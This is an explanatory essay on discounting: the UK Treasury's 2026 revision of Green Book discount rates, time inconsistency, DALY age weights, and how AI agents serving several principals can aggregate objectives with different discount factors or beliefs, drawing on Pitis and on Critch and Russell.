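UK government departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) when they weigh the costs and benefits of major public spending, such as a railway or a flood barrier. The Treasury, the country's finance ministry, introduced falling discount rates in 2003. It restated them in February 2026 in a supplement, *Discounting* (2026), but had already asked two academics, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, to review them. In June, they recommended lower rates in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026).

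| Years from the start of the appraisal | February 2026 guidance | Freeman and Groom's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 31 to 75 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |

The Treasury revised the Green Book's discounting approach on October 28, 2026. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, the government cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% and made other amendments. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. The university confirms only the proposal's headline rate as policy, so the two later steps in the right-hand column are best read as recommendations.

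Each rate applies only to the years in its own band. Under the February guidance, the discount factor for year 30 is 0.3563, and dividing it by 1.03 gives 0.3459 for year 31. A benefit of £1 million in year 100 is worth about £51,000 today under that schedule. It would be worth £32,000 at a flat 3.5% and £78,000 under Freeman and Groom's proposal.

The 3.5% came from a formula with four parts:

$$r = \delta + L + \mu g = 0.5\% + 1.0\% + (1.0 \times 2.0\%)$$

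Pure time preference, $\delta$, is society's preference for having benefits sooner even if nothing else differs. $L$ allows for catastrophes and other risks that appraisals normally leave out. The last term is the *wealth effect*. If consumption per person grows at a rate $g$, people in the future will be richer, and an extra pound will do less for them. $\mu$ measures how quickly the value of a pound falls as people get richer. When $\mu$ is 1.0, a pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

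Only $\delta$, which makes up less than half of the 3.5%, lowers the weight of later people's welfare because it comes later. The growth and catastrophe terms are predictions, and $\mu$ combines evidence about well-being with a moral view about inequality. HM Treasury used a lower rate of 1.5% for health, leaving out the wealth effect because it saw no reason for an extra year of life to lose value as incomes rise.

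For projects that last more than 50 years, the February guidance required a second calculation with $\delta$ at zero. This followed the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which considered pure time preference indefensible where a policy moves wealth irreversibly from the future to the present. Many philosophers would set $\delta$ at zero in every case. In year 100, the second calculation gives a discount factor of 0.077 instead of 0.051, so a benefit that year counts for about 50% more.

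Freeman and Groom keep $\delta$ at 0.5% but recommend dropping the second calculation. They suggest that departments instead publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people could discuss fairness between generations separately. In their formula, they lower growth to 1.5%, raise $\mu$ to 1.25 and subtract 0.5 percentage points because the possibility of rare economic disasters makes saving more valuable. The result is 1.875%, which they round up to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey and other countries' practice. They then add 1 point for risk, since an ordinary project tends to bring the largest benefits when society is already doing well. A project that brings the largest benefits in a disaster, such as pandemic preparation, would get a rate of 1.5%.

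They also want the discount rate to cover only delay and risk. Any other adjustment can be made to the value of the benefits instead and produce the same present value. If ecosystem services become scarcer, for example, officials can raise the price they put on them instead of using a special environmental rate. Similarly, if the money value of a year of healthy life grows by 2% a year and officials discount it at 3.5%, the net rate is about 1.47%, almost exactly the old health rate.

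*Welfare weights* reflect other moral considerations by counting a benefit for more when it reaches poorer people. With Freeman and Groom's figure of 1.25, a benefit to someone with half another person's income counts 2.4 times as much. They suggest that these weights could change over time as poor regions catch up with rich ones. The weight would fall from 2.4 towards 1 as the incomes converged, but the rule linking weight to income would stay the same.

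### Why uncertainty makes the rate fall

The Treasury lowered the rate in steps because nobody knows the future values of the numbers in its formula. The economist Martin Weitzman gave the classic version of this argument in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). He argued that someone unsure of the right rate should average the discount factors rather than the rates.

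In a constructed example, the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% forever or 5% forever. The last column gives the effective rate, the single annual rate that would produce the average discount factor.

| Years ahead | Factor at 1% | Factor at 5% | Average factor | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.614 | 0.760 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.087 | 0.348 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.008 | 0.189 | 1.7% |
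| 200 | 0.137 | 0.0001 | 0.068 | 1.4% |

At ten years both possibilities contribute a good deal to the average. By year 100, the 5% case has shrunk the benefit to almost nothing, and nearly all of the expected present value comes from the 1% case. The effective rate therefore moves towards 1%, although nobody has become more confident that 1% is right. (The same averaging applies to a group whose members have different discount factors.)

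The argument holds only if the uncertainty persists. If a coin toss chose between 1% and 5% afresh each year, high and low years would largely cancel out, and the effective rate would stay at about 2.96% at every time horizon. For this reason, Freeman and Groom find the old schedule, which the Treasury took from older models fitted to American interest rates, too steep. In British consumption data from 1830 to 2025, ordinary fluctuations are too small and too short-lived to lower the rate much. They estimate that uncertainty about whether growth will settle into a lasting slow phase lowers the rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century.

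Another economist, Christian Gollier, pointed out in 2004 that averaging future values instead of discount factors seems to give the opposite answer. Over a hundred years, £1 grows to £2.70 at 1% and £131.50 at 5%. The average is about £67, which implies an effective rate of 4.3%, and this rate climbs towards 5% over longer periods. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010 by accounting for how much people value money in each possible future. An extra pound is worth less to people in a world where investments have earned 5% for a century, because they are richer. With this adjustment, both methods give an effective rate that falls towards the lowest possible rate. Weitzman's conclusion survives, but it needs an assumption about what money is worth in each future, which the simple average of discount factors leaves out.

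### Breakpoints that move with the judge

"After year 30" can mean thirty years after a fixed date, or thirty years after someone makes the judgment. The Green Book counts from the start of each appraisal, so its breakpoints move with the date of the appraisal, and a department that appraises a project in 2066 starts again at year 0.

This can reverse a decision. In a constructed example, a government can collect 100 in year 40 or 189.6 in year 60. If it decides today under the February schedule, it discounts the twenty years between the two dates at 3.0%, so the later sum is worth $189.6/1.03^{20} = 105.0$ in year-40 terms and waiting is better. If it decides in year 40, it discounts the same twenty years at 3.5%, so the later sum is worth $189.6/1.035^{20} = 95.3$ and collecting the 100 is better.

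| Year of judgment | Later sum in year-40 terms, moving breakpoints | Later sum in year-40 terms, calendar breakpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.0 | 105.0 |
| 20 | 100.0 | 105.0 |
| 40 | 95.3 | 105.0 |

The government prefers the later sum until about year 20, when the two options are almost equal in value, and then prefers the earlier sum, even though no new information has arrived and neither sum has changed. If the breakpoints stay on their calendar dates, the years from 41 to 60 keep the 3.0% rate whoever is judging, and the government's preference does not reverse.

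Let $D(n)$ be the discount factor for a delay of $n$ years. A judge in year $s$ who uses moving breakpoints gives a benefit in year $t$ the weight $D(t-s)$. With calendar breakpoints, the weight is $D(t)/D(s)$. Every weight has the same divisor $D(s)$, so dividing by it doesn't change how the benefits rank.

The difference matters for planning because state augmentation works only when the breakpoints are fixed to calendar years. If they move with the judge, a judge in year 0 gives year 60 0.55 times the weight of year 40, while a judge in year 40 gives it 0.50 times the weight. No single reward function can give both ratios, so the two judges are in effect different agents with different goals.

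Lower rates only shift the range of year-60 sums for which the ranking reverses. Under the February schedule, that range is about 181 to 199. Under Freeman and Groom's rates of 3.0% and 2.5%, it is about 164 to 181, so a sum of 189.6 ranks first on both dates.

### Strotz's two remedies

Robert Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56) analyzed dynamic inconsistency, in which people make plans that they later stop endorsing. He showed that when discounting depends only on distance from the present, only a constant rate never causes such reversals. At a constant rate, a twenty-year gap between two benefits reduces the weight of the later one relative to the earlier one by the same proportion, however far away the pair is.

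Someone whose discount rate isn't constant may not notice the problem, and will then keep making plans and abandoning them. Strotz offered two remedies for people who do notice. They can either bind themselves now so that they can't change course later, or take their later choices as given and pick the best plan that they will actually follow.

Suppose the project in the constructed example costs 27 to build today. Its present value is 27.8 if the government waits until year 60 to collect, and 26.5 if it collects in year 40. An official who doesn't foresee the reversal builds the project expecting 27.8, but the government of year 40 takes the early sum, so the project loses 0.5 in present value.

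An official who plans around the later choice works backwards from it. The government of year 40 will collect early, so the project is worth 26.5 and the official turns it down. If a law or contract can bind that government to wait, the project is once again worth building, as long as the binding costs less than about 0.8.

The parent deciding about the walk to school also worked backwards but needed neither remedy, because the parent in year 1 and the parent in year 2 agreed on the whole plan. Here the official in year 0 and the government in year 40 disagree about how much year 60 matters, and working backwards only lets the official predict the disagreement.

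Whether a government should bind its successors depends on why the discount rate falls. If it falls because of a real preference for the near term, today's officials and their successors want different things, and binding settles the conflict in favor of whoever acts first. If it falls because of uncertainty, binding may prevent successors from using what is learned later.

In the 1% or 5% example, suppose a government must choose between 100 in year 40 and 160 in year 60. Judged today, the later sum is worth 118.8 in year-40 terms, so waiting looks better. But suppose everyone will know the true rate by year 40. If it is 1%, the later sum will be worth 131.1 and the government should wait. If it is 5%, the later sum will be worth only 60.3 and the government should take the 100. An official today would endorse both choices, so the best plan is to put off the decision until year 40. A government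 that takes the 100 after learning that the rate is 5% is therefore not being inconsistent.

The inconsistency comes back if the government of year 40 has learned nothing and restarts the schedule, again treating 1% and 5% as equally likely. It then values the later sum at 95.7 and collects early. The mistake is therefore to restart the schedule without updating it, and the promised five-year reviews could do much to prevent that. Many people who answered Freeman and Groom's survey expect growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. With $\mu$ at 1.25, that would take about 0.6 points off the rate. This fall is tied to calendar dates, so an official in the 2090s who still used a 3% headline rate would be discounting as if growth had not slowed. A review that lowered the headline rate as growth slowed would approximate calendar breakpoints.

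Rankings can also reverse after a review of the evidence, which is a better reason than the passing of years alone. If the constructed sums fell in years 5 and 25 instead, the headline rate would apply throughout. The later sum would be worth 95.3 at 3.5%, ranking below the earlier one, and 105.0 at 3%, ranking above it. The 2026 cut from 3.5% to 3%, which followed such a review, would therefore reverse the choice.

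### Years of life weighted by age

Moral weights can also vary with each person's age. The first Global Burden of Disease study, carried out for the World Bank in the early 1990s, measured lost health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life. An early death counts as the loss of all the years the person would otherwise have lived, and a year of illness counts as the loss of a fraction of a year, depending on its severity.

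The study didn't count every year equally. It multiplied a year lived at age $x$ by

$$w(x) = C\,x\,e^{-0.04x}, \qquad C \approx 0.1658$$

The factor $x$ makes the weight rise from zero at birth to a peak at $1/0.04 = 25$ years, after which the exponential brings it down. The weight is about 0.68 at age 5, 1.52 at 25 and 0.71 at 70, and it is above 1 from about age 9 to 55. The constant $C$ kept the world's total burden roughly the same as it would have been with equal weights. Unlike the Green Book's schedule, the curve has no breakpoints. It also can't cause Strotz's kind of reversal, because a year at 25 counts about 2.2 times as much as a year at 70 whether the person judging is 20 or 60.

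Christopher Murray, who designed the measure, defended the weights in *Quantifying the Burden of Disease* (1994). He argued that children and many old people depend on adults in the middle of life for physical, emotional and financial support, so illness in those years also harms people other than the patient. He didn't intend the weights to represent earnings. He also thought they didn't discriminate between people as weights for race or income would, because everyone who lives a full life passes through every age.

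The study also discounted future years at 3%, and the two adjustments together have a different effect than either has alone. The following table shows a hypothetical example in which everyone would otherwise have lived to 80.

| Age at death | Years lost | Age weights only | 3% discounting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 84.1 | 29.8 | 36.4 |
| 25 | 55 | 58.5 | 26.9 | 32.5 |
| 60 | 20 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 11.0 |

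With age weights alone, the loss from a five-year-old's death rises from 75 to 84.1, because the child also loses the heavily weighted years of early adulthood. Discounting is what makes the death count for less, because those years are far in the future. By contrast, a year of the same illness counts less than half as much at 5 as at 25, since a child who recovers still has the heavily weighted years to come.

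In *Disability-Adjusted Life Years* (1997), Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson objected to the age weights. They argued that if health at 25 matters more because other people depend on 25-year-olds, consistency would require extra weight for anyone else whom others depend on. A parent of four would count for more than a childless person of the same age, and a high earner might count for more than someone without a job. Murray deliberately ignored such differences in his study. Anand and Hanson also thought that the age weights conflated the value of people's health to themselves with their usefulness to others.

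This is a serious problem for the argument from dependence, because age is only a rough guide to who supports whom. The argument from full lives avoids this problem, but it doesn't cover people who never receive the high weights. A woman who was 70 when the study introduced the weights had been 25 in the 1940s, when nobody was giving her years extra weight, so she only ever got the low weight. A child who dies at 6 after a year of illness never reaches the high weights either.

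The 2010 edition of the study, also led by Murray and published in 2012, dropped both age weights and discounting. His team had consulted philosophers, ethicists and economists, and wanted a simpler measure of how much health people had lost, separate from how much society should value it. In the constructed table, this means using the "years lost" column unadjusted. A death at 5 then counts for 3.75 times as much as a death at 60, up from 3.3 times with both adjustments.

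In 1994 Murray also used a separate argument to defend discounting. Suppose a health service can buy a year of healthy life for £10,000 at any time, and can invest its money at 3%. With £1 million it can buy 100 years now, or wait twenty years and buy 181. If a year of life counts the same whenever it comes, waiting always looks better, so the service never treats anyone. Discounting health at 3% removes the incentive to delay. The 2010 team could drop discounting because counting past and present losses doesn't involve deciding when to spend, but a government that uses the count to plan its budget still has to choose a rate.

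## Work and play: combining objectives with different discount factors

When the British Treasury discounted health at 1.5% a year and most other benefits at 3.5%, it combined two objectives with different discount factors. An agent that works for several people will often have to do the same, because some people are more patient than others. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that an agent can't do this consistently if it reapplies the same weights at every step. It also derives a rule for changing the weights that keeps the agent consistent.

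### Four plans

In Pitis's example, an agent either plays or works each day. Play pays 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5. Work pays only 0.3, but its discount factor is 0.9. The agent gives both objectives a weight of 1 and adds up the discounted totals. (A reward of $r$ every day forever is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$, which makes endless work worth 0.3/0.1 = 3.)

| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
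|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. A second day of play would add 0.25, but the agent would lose a day of work worth 0.27.

The next day, though, an agent that still weights both objectives at 1 faces the same choice. Play is worth 0.5 that day, work is worth 0.3, and the best plan is again to play once and then work. The agent therefore plays every day and ends up with 1.00, the worst of the four totals, even though it always picked the best available plan.

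An earlier workshop paper by Pitis, Bailey and Ba, *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, links the result to human procrastination. The economists Jackson and Yariv had reached a similar conclusion in *Collective Time Preferences* about a decision maker with several "personalities" that discount at different rates.

Strotz's second remedy, planning around one's own later choices, doesn't help this agent. If the agent expects to play on every later day, playing today gives it 1.00 and working today gives it 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.80, so it still plays. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) applies the same remedy to a planner who sets a company's dividends for shareholders with different discount rates. Even a plain weighted average of the shareholders' discount functions makes this planner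 inconsistent, and the paper looks for an equilibrium policy, which the planner will have no reason to abandon later.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published a well-known argument for adding objectives together, although adding play and work might seem to be the source of the trouble. His argument concerns a group that has to choose between lotteries, meaning options with known chances of various outcomes.

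Harsanyi assumed that each member of the group, and the group as a whole, ranks lotteries coherently. A coherent ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles. Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C. And no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. The one condition Harsanyi added to connect the members to the group is that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

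Pitis applies the theorem to objectives instead of people. Anyone who rejects the weighted sum has to say which condition they would give up. Kolker and colleagues' priority ranking, for example, violates the condition about tiny chances, because even a tiny chance of a gain on the top moral theory can outweigh any gain on a lower one.

Harsanyi's theorem covers a single choice. For a series of choices, Pitis adds dynamic consistency, which means that if two plans begin with the same step, the agent ranks them the same way before and after taking it. He then asks whether the combined preferences can also be Markovian, which means they depend only on the current state.

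### Why the discount factors must be equal

They can't, unless every objective has the same discount factor. The proof comes down to writing the agent's total value in two ways. Let $V_i$ be the value of objective $i$ today and $V_i'$ its value tomorrow, so that $V_i = r_i + \gamma_i V_i'$. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum:

$$V = \sum_i w_i V_i = \sum_i w_i r_i + \sum_i w_i \gamma_i V_i'$$

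If the combined preferences are Markovian and dynamically consistent, they must also have a reward $R$ and a discount factor $\Gamma$ of their own:

$$V = R + \Gamma V' = R + \Gamma \sum_i w_i V_i'$$

Suppose the agent changes its plans for tomorrow in a way that raises objective $i$ by one unit and leaves the others unchanged. The first formula rises by $w_i\gamma_i$ and the second by $\Gamma w_i$. The two formulas describe the same preferences, so these increases must be equal. If the agent has enough different futures to choose from, it follows that $\gamma_i = \Gamma$ for every objective with a nonzero weight. For work and play, $\Gamma$ would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9, which is impossible.

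The table of plans shows the contradiction. On day 0 the agent ranks "play once, then work" above "play twice, then work", by 3.20 to 3.18. Both plans begin with a day of play. After that day, the rest of the first plan is to work forever, worth 3.00, and the rest of the second is to play once and then work, worth 3.20, so the agent now prefers the second plan.

### Changing the weights

Pitis's solution is to give up the Markov condition and keep the others. After every step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor:

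$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\gamma_i$$

After one day, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned. The two figures are the original 3.20 and 3.18 minus the 0.50 the agent has already collected, so the ranking can't change from one day to the next.

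The reward for play depends on how long the agent has been running, so it is non-Markovian. Instead of remembering its whole past, the agent can track one extra number per objective, the objective's current weight. Each day's weight is the previous day's weight times the discount factor, regardless of which days the agent spent playing. If the discount factors are constant, a single count of the days is enough for all the objectives. Adding the weights to the state is ordinary state augmentation, and the agent can then plan as usual.

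Millner and Heal had derived the same rule in economics five years earlier, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (2018), for a group of people who share one stream of consumption, with the weights scaled to sum to 1. They were answering Jackson and Yariv, who had concluded in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) that if people's time preferences differ at all, every efficient way of combining them is inconsistent unless one person dictates.

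Millner and Heal replied that this conclusion depends on an extra assumption, *time invariance*, which requires the group to rank future streams the same way whatever the date. When members' discount factors differ and no single member dictates the ranking, a group that adds up its members' utilities can be consistent or time-invariant, but not both. This choice resembles the one between calendar breakpoints and breakpoints that move with the judge, and Pitis's rule is the calendar version.

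Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues as evidence that real groups behave consistently. The data clearly ruled out a single discount factor shared by the whole household, but were consistent with a model in which weights drift according to the rule. The drifting model includes the shared-factor model as a special case, so it was bound to fit at least as well. Jackson and Yariv ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose payments for a group. Almost everyone who preferred 105 now to 160 a period later, or the reverse, changed their answer when both payments moved one period into the future. Millner and Heal argue that this experiment can't show whether people would have abandoned their plans, because nobody had to revisit a decision after time had passed.

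The rule also explains why a rising money value of health can replace the Treasury's separate discount rate for health. The weight of health relative to money must grow by about 2% a year (a factor of 1.035/1.015), so after forty years it is about 2.2 times its starting value. A department that began a new appraisal in year forty with the original money value would be making the procrastinating agent's mistake.

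### A hotel with two owners

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) addresses Pitis's problem for an agent with several principals. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each pays $1 million that year and earns $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The paper's formulas give the following values, in millions of dollars.

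| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| After one year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| After two years | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| After three years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Alice would like to expand at once and Bob would rather never expand, but the sum is highest if they wait two years. In any year, expanding immediately rather than a year later gives Alice 0.67 more and Bob 1.67 less, as valued in that year. At first their weights are equal, so Bob's loss outweighs Alice's gain. After two years, Alice's weight has fallen to 0.44 and Bob's to 0.11, so her gain counts for 0.30 and his loss for 0.19. An agent that went back to equal weights every year would always decide to wait two more years, and the hotel would never expand.

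An agent with no memory at all can still do fairly well by leaving the decision to chance. If it expands with probability 1/4 each year, the expected sum is about 13.7, better than expanding at once or never. (The paper attaches the 1/4 to staying put, but the figure comes out right only if it is the chance of expanding.)

Bahmani and colleagues prove that the agent can always get the highest possible sum using only a step counter as memory. Their algorithm finds the best plan in a reasonable time, as long as no two discount factors are nearly equal. Memory improves the result and also makes the problem easier to solve. For an agent without memory, even deciding whether some plan reaches a given sum is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. The problem is NP-hard even with just two principals who receive identical rewards.

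Their algorithm starts from the distant future, where the answer is simple. After enough steps, the agent should do whatever the most patient principal wants and use the next most patient principal's preferences only to break ties. The less patient principals lose influence because their weights shrink faster.

### Rule by the first day

In the work and play example, this happens quickly. The last column of the next table gives the reward a day of play would have to offer for the agent to take a day off from work.

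| Day | Weight of play | Weight of work | Play must pay more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.590 | 5.67 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.349 | 107 |

The agent took a day of play worth 0.5 on day 0, but by day 10 it would turn down one worth 100. An identical agent started on day 10 would accept the same day of play. The older agent would refuse because it still follows its preferences from day 0, which gave very little weight to play ten days away.

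Whether this is objectionable depends on who is affected. Millner and Heal defend it with the example of identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune. A planner gives each of them half. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner would ignore how the sisters' wealth came to differ and take some of Bertha's savings to make them equal again. Most people would find that unfair to Bertha. In this example, the day of the inheritance is a natural starting point, and both sisters were present then.

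In their second story, a country discovers an oil field large enough to last for generations. The citizens alive at each time decide how much to extract, and they disagree about how much later generations matter. Millner and Heal predict that each generation will weigh its own members' opinions afresh, because earlier and later generations have no voice in the decision. They don't claim that this is right. A planner who wanted to be fair to every generation could add up the lifetime welfare of everyone who will ever live, and this planner would be consistent.

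Pitis has such cases in mind when he writes about AI systems that serve several generations of principals. If a system follows his rule from the day it starts, people born fifty years later have to live with the time preferences of people who may be dead.

### Two compromises

One of the two ways Pitis considers to limit the influence of the first day's preferences is to keep a commitment for $N$ steps and then reset the weights. The following figures come from a constructed example in which the agent can switch freely between work and play. It plays on the first day after each reset and works until the next reset. The totals use day 0's preferences.

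| Weights reset | What the agent does | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Plays every day | 1.00 |
| Every 2 days | Plays every other day | 2.09 |
| Every 7 days | Plays one day a week | 2.93 |
| Every 10 days | Plays one day in ten | 3.04 |
| Never | Plays on day 0 only | 3.20 |

A week between resets is long enough to recover most of the loss from procrastination, and one day off in seven seems a more sensible life than a single day off followed by work forever. But by the agent's day 0 preferences, taking one day off in seven is slightly worse than never playing, which scores 3.00. The agent is also consistent only between resets. On day 0 it intends to work on day 7, but then it plays that day.

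The other compromise is *historical discounting*, in which past preferences still count but lose influence as they age. A simple version, again constructed for illustration, treats each day as having its own preferences, which start with equal weights for work and play. When the agent decides what to do today, it adds up the weights that today's preferences and all earlier days' preferences give to today, and multiplies each by a factor $\eta$ for every day of its age. The weight of objective $i$ then follows the rule

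$$w_i \leftarrow 1 + \eta\,\gamma_i\,w_i$$

which still needs only one number per objective. If $\eta$ is 0, the past counts for nothing and the agent always plays. If $\eta$ is 0.9, the weights on day 3 are about 1.74 for play and 3.00 for work. A day of play then scores 0.87 and a day of work 0.90, so the agent goes to work after three days of play and stays there, for a total of 3.06 by day 0's preferences. But if $\eta$ is below two thirds, the weight of work never rises far enough and the agent plays forever. A little respect for past commitments has no effect on what this agent does.

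In this version, the weights level off because each one stays below $1/(1-\eta\gamma_i)$. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) applies the same mathematics to an agent that divides resources among people and tries to be fair over time, so it has to track how much each person has received. Without discounting, those totals can grow without limit, and in the paper's experiments the agent failed to learn fair policies as the task got longer. If the agent multiplies each old total by 0.9 before adding the latest benefit, no total can exceed ten times the largest single benefit. With this kind of discounting, the agent learned successfully.

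Kumar and Yeoh also give a moral reason for putting less weight on the past. If Alice is alone for ten rounds and then Bob arrives, an agent with perfect memory may give Bob nearly everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. The twins example suggests the opposite. Bertha has a complaint because the planner forgot what Ada had spent. A single rate of forgetting is unlikely to suit both cases, since Ada was there for the early rounds and Bob wasn't.

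### The combined discount factor

Pitis's theorem leaves one number open. In its general form, the rule divides by the combined discount factor:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\Gamma}$$

The version above sets $\Gamma$ to 1. With $\Gamma$ at 0.9, the weights after one day are 0.56 and 1 instead of 0.5 and 0.9, and the agent compensates by multiplying the whole future by 0.9. The best plan is still worth 3.20. As long as the list of objectives stays the same, any positive $\Gamma$ leads to the same choices, so consistency can't determine which value is right. Pitis calls the choice of $\Gamma$ a normative question.

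The choice of $\Gamma$ starts to matter when a new objective or a new principal arrives. Suppose one joins on day 10 with a weight of 1. If $\Gamma$ is 1, work's weight has fallen to 0.35, so the newcomer counts almost three times as much as work. If $\Gamma$ is 0.9, work's weight is still 1 and the two count equally. If $\Gamma$ is 0.8, work's weight has grown to 3.2, so the newcomer counts less than a third as much. A designer could also set the newcomer's starting weight directly, but either way the designer has to decide how much people who arrive later count relative to those who were there at the start.

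## Dividing a cake: weights that follow whose predictions come true

Pitis's weights shrink at rates known from the start. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) derived a rule under which the weights depend on what the agent sees. Their principals disagree about the facts, whereas the hotel's owners disagreed about how long to wait.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares about its color. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each knows the other's prediction, and neither has changed their mind.

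### The bet

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 based on her beliefs, and Bob expects 27 based on his, so both prefer this policy. It is also *Pareto-optimal*, which means no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, when each judges by their own beliefs.

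A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can't follow this policy. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, giving her the whole cake scores $30r$, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores $30(1-r)$.

| Alice's weight | What the robot does, whatever the color |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits it |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake |

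When Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, so the robot could use the color to break the tie. But Alice would never get more than half the cake, so she could expect at most 20. The same limit applies to Bob when Alice's weight is 2/3. So under any fixed weight, at least one of them expects 20 or less by their own beliefs, instead of 27.

### Multiplying by the probability

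The rule that does produce the bet comes from applying the weights earlier, before anyone has seen the cake. Critch and Russell assume that the robot can choose at random between policies. Given that, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of what Alice expects for herself and what Bob expects for himself. Each expectation is an average over the possible colors, so the sum splits into one part per color:

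$$w_A\,\mathbb{E}_A[U_A] + w_B\,\mathbb{E}_B[U_B] = \sum_{o} \big[\,w_A P_A(o)\,U_A(a_o) + w_B P_B(o)\,U_B(a_o)\,\big]$$

Here $o$ is the color, $a_o$ is what the robot does when it sees that color, and $P_A(o)$ and $P_B(o)$ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to that color. The robot can choose $a_o$ separately for each color, so it gets the largest total by maximizing each bracket separately. In the bracket for red, Alice's utility has weight $w_A P_A(\text{red})$.

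If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing both by their total, which doesn't affect the choice, gives 0.9 and 0.1. Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so she gets the cake.

The same argument works over many steps. After each observation, the agent multiplies each principal's weight by the probability which that principal gave to it:

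$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,P_i(\text{new observation} \mid \text{everything the agent has seen and done so far})$$

This has the same form as Pitis's rule, with a probability in place of the discount factor.

The theorem doesn't set the starting weights. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the paper, that a robot that served only Alice would also be Pareto-optimal. In the cake example, any starting weight for Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82 leads to the same bet. If she starts at 0.9, she gets the whole cake when it is red and still gets half when it is green.

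To see how the weights build up when the disagreement is milder, suppose the robot now divides one cake a day. Alice thinks that 60% of all cakes are red, Bob thinks that 40% are, and neither ever changes their estimate.

| Cakes so far | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Latest cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.60 | 0.40 | Split |
| Red, red | 0.69 | 0.31 | All to Alice |
| Red, red, green | 0.60 | 0.40 | Split |
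| Five reds in a row | 0.88 | 0.12 | All to Alice |

How the cake is divided depends only on how far one color leads the other, and a lead of two is enough for one person to take the whole cake. If Alice is right, red will pull further ahead, and eventually Bob will get nothing. If half of all cakes are red, Alice and Bob are equally wrong, but one of them will still get the whole cake on most days. This is because the lead will vary like the lead of heads over tails in a long run of coin tosses, which is seldom close to zero.

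The forum post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* compares these changes in weight to Kelly betting, a gambling strategy that amounts to dividing one's whole bankroll among the possible outcomes in proportion to how likely one thinks each is. In the original example, Alice would put 0.45 of weight on red and 0.05 on green, while Bob would do the opposite. When the cake turns out red, those who backed red split the pot in proportion to their stakes, so Alice gets 0.9 and Bob gets 0.1.

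As the post observes, a selfish person wouldn't bet like this. In the daily version, raising Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't change her share of that day's cake, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.69 doubles her share. A selfish bettor would therefore care a great deal about crossing 2/3 and very little about other changes in weight. The post concludes that the bets make sense for the group, though not always for each member.

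### Priority and belief

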